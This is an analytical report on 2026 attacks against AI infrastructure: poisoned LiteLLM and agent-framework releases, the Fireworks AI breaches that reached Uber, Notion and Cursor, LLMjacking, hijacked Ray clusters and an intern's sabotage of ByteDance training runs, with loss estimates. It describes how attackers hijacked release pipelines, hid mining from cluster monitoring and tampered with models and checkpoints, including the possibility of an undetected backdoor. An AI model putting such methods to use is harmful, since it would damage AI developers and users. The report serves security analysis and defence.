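After the March attack, LiteLLM moved releases to a private repository, signed its Docker images and restricted publishing to an account tied to one office laptop, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. It also adopted Trusted Publishers, a PyPI system that replaces permanent publishing credentials with short-lived ones. FutureSearch had argued that this system would have stopped the March attack because the attacker would have had to take over the release process itself, which an attacker did in October.

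LiteLLM published its analysis of the attack on 23 October. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) quotes the analysis and gives the timeline.

On 27 May, someone added a settings file to one of LiteLLM's public repositories. The file contained the master key to a deployment of the company's Agent Platform, a tool for managing AI agents. The team quickly spotted the mistake, overwrote the file and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but the master key was not revoked.

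On 10 October, 136 days after the key was published, an unknown attacker used it to get into the platform. The platform held a GitHub token so that AI agents could propose code changes, but the token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried the owner's full rights. That evening, the attacker used the token to steal two engineers' tokens, then deleted the records of the theft within minutes.

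**Earlier in the week of 21 October**, LiteLLM temporarily let any two engineers start and approve a release without the office laptop, so that it could publish bug fixes more often. The attacker may have been waiting for such a change or may have been lucky.

Between 10:08 and 11:08 UTC on 21 October, the attacker overrode the protections on LiteLLM's code and redirected the release process to a lookalike repository, whose owner's name differed by one hyphen. The attacker then started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Version 1.107.0 reached PyPI at 11:39, and malicious Docker images followed at 11:46. Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security firm Upwind, reported the attack at 12:06. PyPI quarantined the release at 13:23, and by 14:20 LiteLLM had removed the malicious images or pointed their labels to clean ones.

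LiteLLM's own release system had built and signed the malicious version. A valid signature shows only that a file came from that system, so it gave no protection once the attacker controlled the system's inputs. Docker users, who had not been exposed in March, were exposed in October, except for enterprise customers with access to a private registry.

News reports from the first two days give a different cause. In its early updates, LiteLLM said it suspected that the attacker had exploited a recently patched flaw in an internal server and taken the engineers' tokens from its logs. LiteLLM has kept those updates online with a warning that parts of them are inaccurate.

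The first report came after 27 minutes in October, compared with 79 in March. But PyPI then took another 77 minutes to quarantine the release, about as long as the 72 minutes it took in March.

### From 237,000 possible downloads to 49,000

The security firm Socket puts LiteLLM's downloads at about 23 million a week, according to Help Net Security. At that average rate, about 2,280 a minute, LiteLLM would have been downloaded about 237,000 times in the 104 minutes that the October release was on PyPI.

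This figure is the most direct downloads PyPI would have had at normal traffic, and it is far from a count of victims. Many projects specify an exact version, so they would have downloaded older, clean releases. Mirrors, servers that keep copies of public packages, may download a new release without running it. Build systems often reinstall everything each time a programmer changes the code, so one busy company could account for hundreds of downloads in a day.

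*How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) says Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version, roughly a fifth of the ceiling. The article also cites a report that the attack is believed to have hit tens of thousands of users, but 49,000 downloads could come from far fewer people or organisations.

The same calculation for March, using PyPI's estimate of 1,700 installs a minute, gives about 258,000 installs. PyPI counted 119,000, or 46% of that. The lower share in October might mean that more projects had pinned their versions after the first attack. The two estimates of normal traffic come from different organisations, but even using the lower end of PyPI's range for October, that month's share would be only about a third.

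The sum also excludes the poisoned Docker images, which were available for over two and a half hours. It misses any copies passed on by companies' private mirrors, each of which may have downloaded the release once and supplied hundreds of machines, possibly after PyPI had blocked it. Nobody can convert 49,000 downloads into a number of affected organisations without data from the organisations themselves.

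### Microsoft, Tensorlake and PyTorch

On 17 November 2026, an attacker published two malicious releases of agent-framework, Microsoft's official package for building AI agents. PyPI quarantined the first after 31 minutes, but the attacker could still publish and uploaded the second two minutes later. PyPI removed the second after about eight minutes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026).

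The package has 192,534 monthly downloads, according to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026). At the average rate for a 30-day month, that is about 140 downloads in 31 minutes, or about 175 including the second release's eight minutes. TechRadar estimates around 150 from slightly higher daily figures. TechRadar's opening claim that hundreds of thousands of developers rely on the package daily doesn't fit its own figure of about 6,900 downloads a day.

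The malware copied stored credentials and also tried to get new ones from cloud services, although researchers at the security firm StepSecurity found no confirmation that any service granted them. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder told Help Net Security that a build system that can request new tokens "is itself a credential". A victim who changes every stored password could therefore still leave the attacker with a way in. By the time of these reports, nobody had explained how the attacker got the right to publish as Microsoft.

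An even smaller case could have spread by itself. On 8 October, researchers found a malicious release of the package for Tensorlake, a platform that runs AI agents in isolated environments. It had been published about 11 minutes earlier, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026). At its average rate of about 12,000 downloads a week, the package would have been downloaded only about 13 times in that period. But the malware was a worm, and it tried to release infected versions of any other packages a victim had the right to publish.

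PyTorch, a framework that many researchers use to train models, had a similar problem in December 2022. An attacker uploaded a malicious package to PyPI under the same name as a component that PyTorch's nightly test builds needed, and some installations fetched the attacker's version. The malware copied private login keys and other files. PyTorch's developers warned everyone who had used PyPI's installer to get the nightly Linux build between 25 and 30 December, but the stable releases were safe. The attack lasted five days, compared with minutes or hours in the 2026 cases.

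### Whether fast removal limits the damage

Removing a bad release quickly greatly limits how many people install it. If the March releases had stayed on PyPI for a week and people had kept installing them at the same rate, the count would have approached 8 million instead of 119,000. But for those who did install one, the theft was probably over within minutes, and removing the package did not cancel any stolen credentials.

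In October the attacker began using the stolen credentials after PyPI had removed the release. About four and a half hours after data left the victims' systems, Wiz saw the attacker test AWS credentials and check whether they gave access to AI models, a common first step towards LLMjacking. The malware appeared on PyPI at 11:39, so the tests cannot have started before about 16:00, more than two and a half hours after the quarantine. In a small number of environments, the attacker also listed the account's users, roles and keys. These are the clearest reported uses of what was stolen in the October release.

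The two attacks on LiteLLM also depended on credentials that should no longer have worked. Aqua had not replaced all of its credentials, which left TeamPCP a way back into Trivy almost three weeks after the first disclosure. LiteLLM's master key was still valid four and a half months after the company decided to cancel it. A company that installed the March release and never learned of it could likewise still have working credentials that should have been cancelled.

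Cancelling credentials can also be difficult. StepSecurity warned that replacing stored secrets does not cancel identity tokens that a cloud service has already issued. If a victim cancelled a stolen GitHub token, the Tensorlake malware could run code designed to wipe the victim's home directory, so victims had to remove the malware first.

Even a few installations can lead to a large attack if one of the victims can publish popular software. A single compromised build system at LiteLLM led to 119,000 downloads of malware, so 13 downloads of a worm are not necessarily harmless. Stopping an attack after 11 minutes makes such a victim less likely but doesn't rule one out.

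PyPI recommends waiting, for example three days, before installing new releases. This would have protected users from all the bad LiteLLM and agent-framework releases, since PyPI caught each within hours. It might have failed in the PyTorch case, where the malicious package stayed available for more than three days. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, and it relies on someone else finding the malware in the meantime. Automated scanners and researchers can do that, but in March the person who raised the alarm was himself a victim.

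Delay and removal would both matter more if the next release destroyed data, as NotPetya did through a tampered software update in 2017, because changing passwords afterward would not help. TeamPCP seems to have had the ability to destroy data. According to Help Net Security, researchers at the security firm Aikido described a wiper that the group deployed against systems in Iran. The LiteLLM releases stole credentials, but the same access would have let the attackers distribute destructive code.

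### The five measures

| | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | Microsoft agent-framework, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Over 119,000 downloads; 2,488 corporate domains in the archive | About 49,000 downloads from PyPI, plus Docker images | Perhaps 140 to 190 downloads |
| Sensitivity | Cloud credentials, database passwords, private login keys | Similar, plus browser logins and logins for AI coding tools | Cloud credentials and attempts to obtain new ones |
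| Time undetected | 79 minutes from upload to first report | 11 days in LiteLLM's GitHub organisation; 27 minutes for the release | At most 31 minutes for the first release; unknown for the publishing access |
| Recoverability | Good for machines, poor for copied data | Good for machines, poor for copied data | Harder if cloud services issued new tokens |
| Measured loss | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

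The unknown losses matter most for the March attack, which had the widest reach. To cross the threshold of $1 billion in damage, it would have had to cause an average loss of about $400,000 for each of the 2,488 domains in the archive. Most companies could probably replace their credentials and rebuild a few machines for much less, so a total that large would require some very expensive follow-on break-ins. Those losses would be hard to add up, because a company that discovers an intruder in its cloud account months later may never connect it to a package that one of its build systems installed in March.

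## The two breaches at Fireworks AI, October 2026

Follow-on losses are easier to trace when the breached supplier has well-known customers who must publicly explain what happened. Fireworks AI, an inference host in San Mateo, California, had two breaches in October 2026. Three customers then described what they had lost: the ride-hailing company Uber, the workplace software company Notion and the coding-tool company Cursor. Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

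### What an inference host holds

An inference host handles customers' questions and the model's answers but doesn't have to keep them. Fireworks says its inference service keeps neither by default, according to Infobae's *Notion confirmó que conversaciones con su asistente de IA quedaron expuestas* (2026).

The host has to keep other material, including the datasets of examples that customers upload to tune models to their own businesses, and the weights of the tuned models. When it announced new funding in July, Fireworks (2026) named Uber and Shopify as companies that train and run custom models on its platform.

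Customers also give the host their keys to other systems. An evaluation job, which runs a model on test questions and scores its answers, may need a key to the storage account that holds the questions or to another company's model that does the scoring. Programmers usually put these keys in environment variables, which are settings a program reads when it starts.

### Stolen credentials in early October

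On 6 October Fireworks found that somebody was using its internal credentials to read the environment variables of customers' evaluation jobs. It contacted affected customers between 7 and 9 October and published a bulletin on the 9th, according to ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach*. The bulletin mentioned a "limited number" of accounts. At first, Fireworks reported no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models, datasets, training data, personal information or inference traffic, according to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*.

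Uber's investigation later dated the theft of its drivers' data to 7 October, ITPro reported. That was a day after Fireworks had spotted the intruder, so some of the stolen credentials probably still worked. Fireworks told Uber about the breach on 9 October, the date of the bulletin. The bulletin may have been accurate as far as Fireworks knew, because the drivers' data was in cloud storage that Uber's own security team oversaw. But a customer who relied on the bulletin would have badly underestimated the damage.

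By 9 November, Fireworks' list of what the intruder had reached also included account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal.

Customers' model weights were therefore among the stolen material. The "incomplete" weights could be versions saved partway through training, which might work nearly as well as the finished models, or only some of a model's files, which might not work at all. Even a partial copy can be valuable, because customers often tune an open model by training a small set of extra weights to go on top of it. Anyone can download the open model, so a thief with only the extra weights would have the whole custom version. To most thieves, that is still worth far less than an unreleased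 frontier model.

### The breach through a cloud provider

On 23 October attackers broke into an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day somebody used that access to reach the machines and run an unauthorised program, which exposed more customer data. Fireworks says it detected the activity the same day. Claims Journal reported that a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the breach included tens of thousands of files, some with customer data.

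Fireworks publicly described the second breach on 9 November, 16 days after it happened. Press accounts differ on what the intruder took. Greig reports that internal data, billing records and datasets were taken in the second breach, while Claims Journal reports that the billing records and some datasets were taken in the first. Fireworks linked the first breach, in early October, to a criminal group, but didn't say who was responsible for the second.

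According to TechRadar, the company also said that, as of 25 October, it had detected no further successful intrusion on its customer platform. That statement doesn't cover the development machines. Companies often copy customer data to development machines for testing, and these tend to have weaker protection.

### Uber's drivers

The attackers used Fireworks' credentials to enter a storage area that Uber had set up for its work with Fireworks. They took images of driving licences, along with names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. Uber's alerts were on but did not go off, because the attackers used valid credentials and the normal route for data between the two companies.

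The known number of victims grew as states published Uber's notices. Early counts from Massachusetts, South Carolina and Rhode Island totaled 7,870, according to Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information*. ITPro later found at least 16,236. Uber then told Oregon's attorney general that it had notified 149,346 people in total, according to UA.News' *Uber reports data breach affecting nearly 150,000 drivers*. That is the best figure available because it comes from Uber and covers every state. The 19-fold increase came from slow reporting and doesn't mean the theft was still going on.

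Most of these drivers had probably never heard of Fireworks. They gave their licences to Uber because they needed to work. A criminal can use a licence image for identity fraud long after Fireworks has replaced its credentials.

### Notion's chat transcripts

Notion used Fireworks to run open models and to classify conversations for Insights, a feature that shows administrators how their staff use Notion's AI assistant. On 2 November Fireworks told Notion that attackers had accessed a small set of data, which at first seemed to be synthetic test data. Notion disconnected from Fireworks the next day and deleted everything it had stored there. On 6 November Fireworks warned that real customer data might be involved, and on 8 November it confirmed that the attackers had taken chat transcripts.

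Fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces were the source of the transcripts, and most transcripts had no label identifying the writer or the workspace, according to Arghire (2026) in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*. The missing labels give only partial protection because, as Thomas points out in *Notion AI*, a conversation can itself contain a name, a case number or a password.

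Notion contacted affected customers on 9 November, 16 days after the intruder reached the development machines. On 11 November it cancelled the Notion keys it had found in the transcripts, and the next day it warned other companies whose keys appeared there. An attacker could have used any of those keys in the meantime.

According to Infobae, Notion says Fireworks had promised by contract not to keep its data. Notion's notice doesn't explain why the transcripts were in storage. UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers' chats* reports that TechCrunch ties the loss to the cloud provider and the development machines. Somebody may have copied real transcripts there to test the classification, which would also explain why Fireworks first took them for test data. If so, Fireworks could correctly say that the breach had not affected its inference service, even though customers'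 conversations had leaked.

### Cursor and the malicious extension

Cursor, a SpaceX-owned maker of AI coding tools, had given Fireworks a key to a storage area the two companies used to share data. An attacker obtained the key and copied old coding-session records, mostly from 2025, belonging to users who had not turned on Cursor's Privacy Mode. Some records contained working credentials that gave access to several of Cursor's internal tools, including archived code and customer-support data, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*.

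The attacker found, among other things, a credential for publishing to Cursor's extension marketplace. On 29 October the attacker used it to replace the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, with a malicious copy. The copy was available for about 11 hours and affected at most 5,000 users. It tried to give the attacker lasting remote access to each user's computer, but a key step would have failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*.

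The malware also collected the names of stored passwords and keys, but not their values. With that list, the attacker would have known which machines to break into first, as Calum Hall of the security firm Phorion explained in Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026). Some of those machines probably belonged to programmers who publish software, so the attack could have led to another like the ones on LiteLLM.

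Cursor says the session records came from under 0.05% of its users and the exposed credentials affected under 0.01% of its customers, according to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*. These percentages don't measure severity well, because the attacker got into Cursor's internal tools with only a handful of credentials.

The link between the two companies was uncertain for two weeks. In early November Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, said in a podcast that stolen Fireworks keys had led to the Cursor attack, but neither company had confirmed it, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Cursor confirmed the link in its incident report on 13 November. If it had not, a count of incidents would probably have listed the malicious extension as a separate attack on a coding tool. It is still unclear which of the two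 Fireworks breaches exposed the key, though the theft of stored secrets in early October seems more likely.

### LLMjacking and its costs

Fireworks believes the criminals behind the early October breach wanted to sell access to language models. The security firm Sysdig named this crime LLMjacking in May 2024 and estimated that it could cost a victim over $46,000 a day, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover 'LLMjacking' Scheme Targeting Cloud-Hosted AI Models* (2024).

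In November 2026, Google's threat researchers and its incident-response business, Mandiant, published figures from real cases. Charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and totalled $1 million at some organisations before they cut off the thieves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*. These are some of the worst cases Mandiant saw, so they don't show the typical loss.

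Google also said that one group of criminals breaks in and another runs a service that collects and resells the stolen access. A reseller called Jet Night offers unlimited use for about $60 a month, compared with $100 to $250 for a similar legitimate subscription. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that one of Jet Night's suppliers made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, costing the victim nearly $1 million. Jet Night would need almost 17,000 monthly subscriptions to take in that much, so the victim probably lost far more than the criminals earned.

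The number of calls is a poor guide to the cost. Wiz followed two companies whose keys leaked in the October attacks on AI platforms. One key received about 800,000 calls in 30 hours, and about 90% succeeded. The other received about 1.7 million in 13 hours, and more than a million succeeded. Infobae reported that the calls on the two keys together cost over $100,000 at list prices. If the total was close to that, each successful call cost about six cents, compared with almost $2 in the Jet Night case. The difference presumably comes from the choice of model and the length of the requests.

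In both of Wiz's cases, somebody tested the key within 30 minutes of the theft, but heavy use didn't begin for four days in one case and seven in the other. A company that cancelled its keys within a day of the theft would have avoided nearly all the charges. Fireworks warned customers that deleting a key from its platform doesn't cancel it, so they must also cancel it with the company that issued it.

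A company can become a victim without using AI. In several of Mandiant's cases, intruders turned on AI services that had been switched off in the victim's cloud account. Technical limits stop some attacks. Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* describes a case from May 2026 in which criminals sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the cloud service slowed them down. A spending cap would also limit the bill, but it could shut down the victim's own product once the thieves reached it.

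### OpenCode and the other October attacks

Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for AI developers that reported security incidents between October and early November. It found no flaw common to all of them and too little evidence to blame a single group for the incidents.

One was OpenCode, a tool for writing code with AI models. On 16 October attackers got into OpenCode Console, the part of the service that manages users' keys to AI companies. Users reported unauthorised charges ranging from several hundred dollars to more than $1,000, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026). OpenCode warned affected users the next day but has not disclosed how the attackers got in.

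OpenCode called the incident a large-scale distillation attack. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a more capable one, which is much cheaper than building the same ability from scratch. Wiz, by contrast, describes the resale of stolen access as one of the main consequences of the October attacks. It agrees that distillation may increase demand for stolen keys, but doesn't link any laboratory to the break-ins.

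A large bill can't show whether the access was resold or used for distillation, because both produce many requests to the best models. The content of the requests would be better evidence. A reseller's customers ask about thousands of unrelated things, while somebody collecting training data would probably work through organised sets of questions. In the case from May, the security firm CrowdStrike inferred resale because many of the requests seemed to come from a service's customers. OpenCode may have similar evidence for distillation, but without such evidence its explanation is only a claim. Both explanations could also be true, since a reseller can sell access to someone who is training a model.

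Users are billed the same amount either way, but the AI companies have more at stake because a competitor could use the stolen answers to copy some of their models' abilities.

### Demonstrations of weak separation between customers

Hosts save money by running several customers' models on the same machines, with software to keep the models apart. Wiz's researchers have broken through that separation several times in demonstrations, and Wiz reported the flaws to the companies so they could fix them.

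In 2024 the researchers uploaded a model to Hugging Face that ran their code when the service loaded it. From there they gained enough access to the underlying cluster that they could have reached other customers' private models. That year they also found the shared network at Replicate that Gu and colleagues describe. Both companies fixed the problems.

Wiz also found serious flaws in Nvidia's container software in 2024 and 2025. This software lets programs in isolated compartments, called containers, use Nvidia's processors. A malicious program could have used the flaws to escape its container and take control of the whole machine. Wiz estimated that each flaw affected more than a third of cloud environments. Such flaws are especially worrying because competing hosts often rely on the same software.

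Neither Fireworks breach is known to have involved such a flaw. In early October the intruder had the company's own credentials, which already worked across customers' accounts, so stronger isolation between customers might have made little difference. Cybernews reported that Fireworks afterwards removed unnecessary high-level rights and made it harder to create unauthorised credentials.

### The five measures

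| | Fireworks, early October | Fireworks, 24 October | OpenCode, 16 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | A limited number of accounts; 149,346 people notified by Uber | Tens of thousands of files, by one account; under 1% of Notion workspaces | Unknown number of users |
| Sensitivity | Keys, driving licences, datasets, incomplete models | Chat transcripts, some with passwords or keys | Keys to paid AI models |
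| Time undetected | Unknown | At most about a day on Fireworks' machines | Unknown; users warned within about a day |
| Recoverability | Good for keys, poor for licences and weights | Good for keys, poor for transcripts | Good once users cancel their keys |
| Measured loss | None published | None published | Hundreds of dollars to over $1,000 for users who reported charges |

The malicious Cursor extension, with up to 5,000 affected users, belongs in one of the two Fireworks columns.

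Known losses are far below $1 billion. The theft of Uber's data alone would reach that figure only if it cost an average of about $6,700 for each person notified. LLMjacking would have to leave 1,000 victims with bills of $1 million each, and Google saw bills that large at only some organisations.

The effect on hosts has varied widely. Investors valued Fireworks at $17.5 billion in July, and in November it was discussing new funding at a valuation of $30 billion to $40 billion, Claims Journal reported. Zeabur, another platform in Wiz's count, announced it would close because of its own breach.

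## Hijacked and sabotaged training clusters: Ray and ByteDance

Criminals who steal AI keys run up bills on somebody else's models. On a training cluster they can take the processors themselves.

A cluster trains a large model by splitting the training data among its processors. After every step, the processors pool their results and make the same adjustments to the model's weights, so if one machine stalls, hundreds of others may have to wait. The training program periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the unfinished model and whatever else the program needs to resume from that point.

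An intruder in a training cluster can mine cryptocurrency on its processors, copy the training data and checkpoints, stop the training run, or tamper with it so that the model learns badly.

### Why strangers could use Ray clusters

Ray is free software that takes a programmer's code and runs it across a cluster of machines. Anyscale, the company that maintains it, lists Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among its users, according to Oligo Security's *ShadowRay*. For years Ray had no login of its own, so anyone who could reach a cluster's control page over the network could make the cluster run any program.

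Security researchers reported the missing login in 2023, along with four bugs. Anyscale fixed the bugs but did not add a login at the time. In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), Anyscale argued that the missing login was not a vulnerability or a bug. Ray is designed to run whatever code its users send, so in Anyscale's view the owner has to keep strangers off the surrounding network. The company also feared that a built-in login would make owners careless about that network, though it promised to add one later.

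Oligo, which sells software that monitors running programs for attacks, replied that many owners were only following Ray's official deployment guide, which encouraged them to let the control page accept connections from any network. The dispute also made the flaw harder to notice. The public catalogue of software flaws rated its severity 9.8 out of 10 but marked it "disputed", and many scanning tools skip disputed entries.

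Anyscale said in its *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* that the problem did not affect its own hosted clusters, which had authentication switched on. That suggests a login would have protected many other owners too, though Anyscale had a point that no login makes it safe to put a cluster on the open internet. After Oligo's report in March 2024, Anyscale released a tool that checks whether outsiders can reach a cluster. Ray 2.52.0 later added an optional login, according to *CVE-2023-48022*, a record kept by INCIBE, Spain's national cyber security institute. Owners who run older versions, or never turn the option on, still depend entirely on their network settings.

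### How many clusters the attackers got into

In its 2024 report, Oligo said that attackers had compromised thousands of servers and also that it had found hundreds of compromised clusters. Both can be true because one cluster contains many machines. The number of victims is less clear. According to TechTarget's *Unpatched flaw in Anyscale's Ray AI framework under attack*, Oligo said it had seen about 500 exposed internet addresses, which could mean hundreds of organisations. Anyscale told TechTarget that no customer had reported related malicious activity, but this is weak evidence because people who run the free version may not be Anyscale's customers.

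Oligo estimated that the machines and computing power that might have been compromised were worth "almost a billion USD". That figure is the value of the equipment, not the loss from the campaign, and most of the equipment presumably still worked once its owners had removed the intruders. A loss of that size would come close to the lower threshold for a catastrophe. The most expensive machine Oligo mentions costs $858,480 a year to rent, so renting about 1,165 of them for a year would cost $1 billion.

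A second campaign came to light in November 2025. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) of Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of Oligo's first report. Elsewhere they give the number as over 200,000 and add that some are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. They also call the rise tenfold, which does not fit a starting point of a few thousand.

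They say "a portion" of the 230,000 exposed servers were vulnerable or already compromised, but not how large a portion. The number of victims could therefore be far smaller than 230,000.

The campaign seems to have continued into 2026. In June, a conference talk listed by OWASP (2026), a software security non-profit, described it as still active and reported a roughly tenfold increase in observed exploitation. Some of that increase may come from researchers watching more closely. The talk's abstract repeats the November figure of 230,000 exposed servers.

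### Mining, theft and the search for more victims

In the first campaign, the attackers mostly mined cryptocurrency. Oligo found that they had also stolen files of scrambled passwords and set up remote control of some machines. The clusters held passwords for live databases, keys to OpenAI accounts and tokens for the payment company Stripe. They also held Hugging Face tokens that would have let a thief replace an organisation's models with altered ones. Oligo warned that an intruder could have tampered with models during training, but it gave no example of an altered model.

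Lumelsky and Elbaz attribute the second campaign to different attackers, who took about 60% of a cluster's capacity, leaving enough for the owner's work to continue, and hid their use of the most expensive processors from Ray's monitoring page. Rival groups broke into the same clusters and shut down each other's mining programs. Attackers used some hijacked clusters to search the internet for further victims, which let the campaign spread by itself. They also used clusters to try to knock websites offline.

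One hijacked cluster had more than 1,000 machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. If the attackers took 60% of it, the owner was losing at least $1.8 million a year, or about $5,000 a day. The loss would have been smaller if many of the machines were otherwise idle.

The attackers stole database passwords from at least one system. A server on another system gave access to a 240 GB archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz show that the intruders could have copied the archive, but do not show that they did. Losing such an archive could cost an AI company far more than the stolen processor time.

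Removing the attackers' accounts barely slowed them down. On 5 November, GitLab, a code-hosting site, removed the account they used to distribute their malware, and five days later they were using GitHub. GitHub blocked them on 17 November, but they had a new account within two hours. The takedowns also left the clusters open to other groups.

### The ByteDance rumour and the lawsuit

On 18 October 2024, messages in several WeChat groups claimed that malicious code had spread to more than 8,000 of ByteDance's training chips and that losses might exceed tens of millions of dollars, according to ChinaTalk's *ByteDance Intern Suxtnets 8000 GPUs*. Three days later, the headline of Rogelberg's (2024) article *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* presented $10 million in damages as a fact.

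ByteDance confirmed that Tian Keyu, an intern it had dismissed in August, had maliciously interfered with model training that summer. But it called the rumoured figures exaggerated and said the incident had not affected its online services or any other commercial project, according to TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024).

The company then sued him in Beijing for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), Insurance Journal (2024) reported. It also sought 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. It alleged he had tampered with a research project in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team shared resources, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024).

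The $10 million figure in Rogelberg's headline is probably much too high. ByteDance claimed only about a ninth of that when it sued for damages, and although a company may play down its losses to reassure the public, it has a reason to count everything it can in a lawsuit.

The court awarded 500,000 yuan (roughly $70,000) for breach of contract. It rejected the 8 million yuan damages claim and the demand for an apology, according to iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

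Accounts of the award differ. iFeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report, based on the ruling, that Tian also had to forfeit all his wages. Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals three years' wages plus some of the company's legal costs, so adding the forfeited wages to it may count the same money twice. Either way, the award was for breach of contract, so it is a poor measure of what the lost training was worth.

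### Ten days or four and a half months

The case returned to the news in October 2026, when Tian had raised nearly $30 million for a new AI company and gave his account on a podcast. He said he had stopped or frozen another intern's programs about five times in about ten days because that intern had been stopping other people's programs.

Former colleagues responded with a long document, which three of them signed. iFeng checked the signatories' backgrounds and found that two were joint first authors on the paper about Goku, one of the affected projects. That supports their claim to have been there, but they are still his accusers. Tian had not answered their detailed allegations by 15 October, according to Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026).

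By their account, the sabotage began in March 2024 with LlamaGen, an image generator that used fewer than 100 processors. Its pictures kept turning into coloured noise, although the metrics engineers usually watch looked normal. The lead researcher spent weeks adjusting settings and checking the storage system. Training recovered after he downloaded a clean copy of a component and restricted access to it, but nobody found the cause until months later, so whoever was responsible could carry on.

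The colleagues say the sabotage then moved to Goku, a video generator that ran on hundreds of processors. Its training broke down every two or three days, and later every two or three hours. Engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked in shifts around the clock. Tian allegedly attended the daily meetings where they discussed what to check next.

On 30 July an engineer found altered code on one of the machines. According to the colleagues, login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owners had used it, and the next day the team found a collection of sabotage programs in his personal folder.

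The allegations have grown over time. Testimony that ChinaTalk quoted in 2024 described two months of attacks, while an anonymous report, *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, alleged five months and at least two projects. The allegations may have grown because the team found the changes to LlamaGen only when it went back through old code. ByteDance and the former colleagues both describe at least two months of tampering. Neither is neutral, but their accounts are closer to each other than to Tian's figure of ten days. The colleagues are the only source for the March start date.

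### What ten lost days cost

If a company rented 1,000 processors at $3 an hour each and they stood idle or produced spoiled work for 10 days, the cost would be 1,000 × $3 × 24 × 10, or $720,000. Lumelsky and Elbaz give $3 to $4 an hour as the cloud price of Nvidia's A100, which many companies use for training. The $720,000 figure assumes that the company can't give the processors other work and has to throw away all 10 days' work.

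At the same prices, if 500 processors ran for 60 days and half of their work was useless, the loss would be $1.08 million, close to ByteDance's claim. Those numbers are only illustrative, but they fit the colleagues' description of a cluster of hundreds of processors that kept failing for two months. A complete stoppage of 8,000 processors would cost $576,000 a day, so losses would take more than 17 days to reach $10 million.

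Even a much larger cluster, with 100,000 processors, would lose $7.2 million a day at this price if all its processor time were wasted. The loss would take about 139 days to reach the $1 billion threshold, and the owner would almost certainly notice a complete failure long before then.

The sum leaves out the engineers' wages, which in the Goku case would have covered more than two months of work by staff in three cities. It also leaves out the cost of delay, which could exceed that of the processors if a company releases a model two months late and loses customers to a competitor.

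If someone secretly sabotages an experiment, the team may also wrongly conclude that the idea was bad and give up on it, a loss that wouldn't appear on any invoice.

Undetected errors in the finished model could be the most serious omission, because they would harm the people who use it. If an intruder planted a backdoor without disturbing the rest of the training, there might be no wasted time to count.

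### Recovery from checkpoints

When a run stops suddenly, the owner can usually load the latest checkpoint and continue. If the program saves one every three hours, a crash destroys at most three hours of work. For 1,000 processors at $3 an hour each, that is $9,000 of computing, plus the time it takes to restart. Repeated crashes are worse, because a run that fails every two hours but saves every three never gets past its last checkpoint.

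Checkpoints also help only if they survive the attack. In September 2024 an engineer at another Beijing company started a command that deleted the files of its AI games department. It ran for 17 hours and erased 89 TB, including years of training material and the company's own models, before maintenance staff stopped it. Prosecutors concluded that he wanted the space for an acquaintance's model. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay 204,000 yuan (about $30,000), according to *AI算法工程師做內鬼 17小時清空公司AI遊戲89TB數據* (2026), a Hong Kong news report. Copies on a separate system that his account could not reach would have made recovery much easier.

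Subtle tampering is harder to undo because the training program saves the damage along with the model. The team has to know when the tampering began and go back to a checkpoint from before then. Huxiu reports that Goku's engineers repeatedly had to discard checkpoints that had taken weeks to produce. The anonymous report also accuses Tian of modifying checkpoints. Restarting from a modified checkpoint can bring the problem back.

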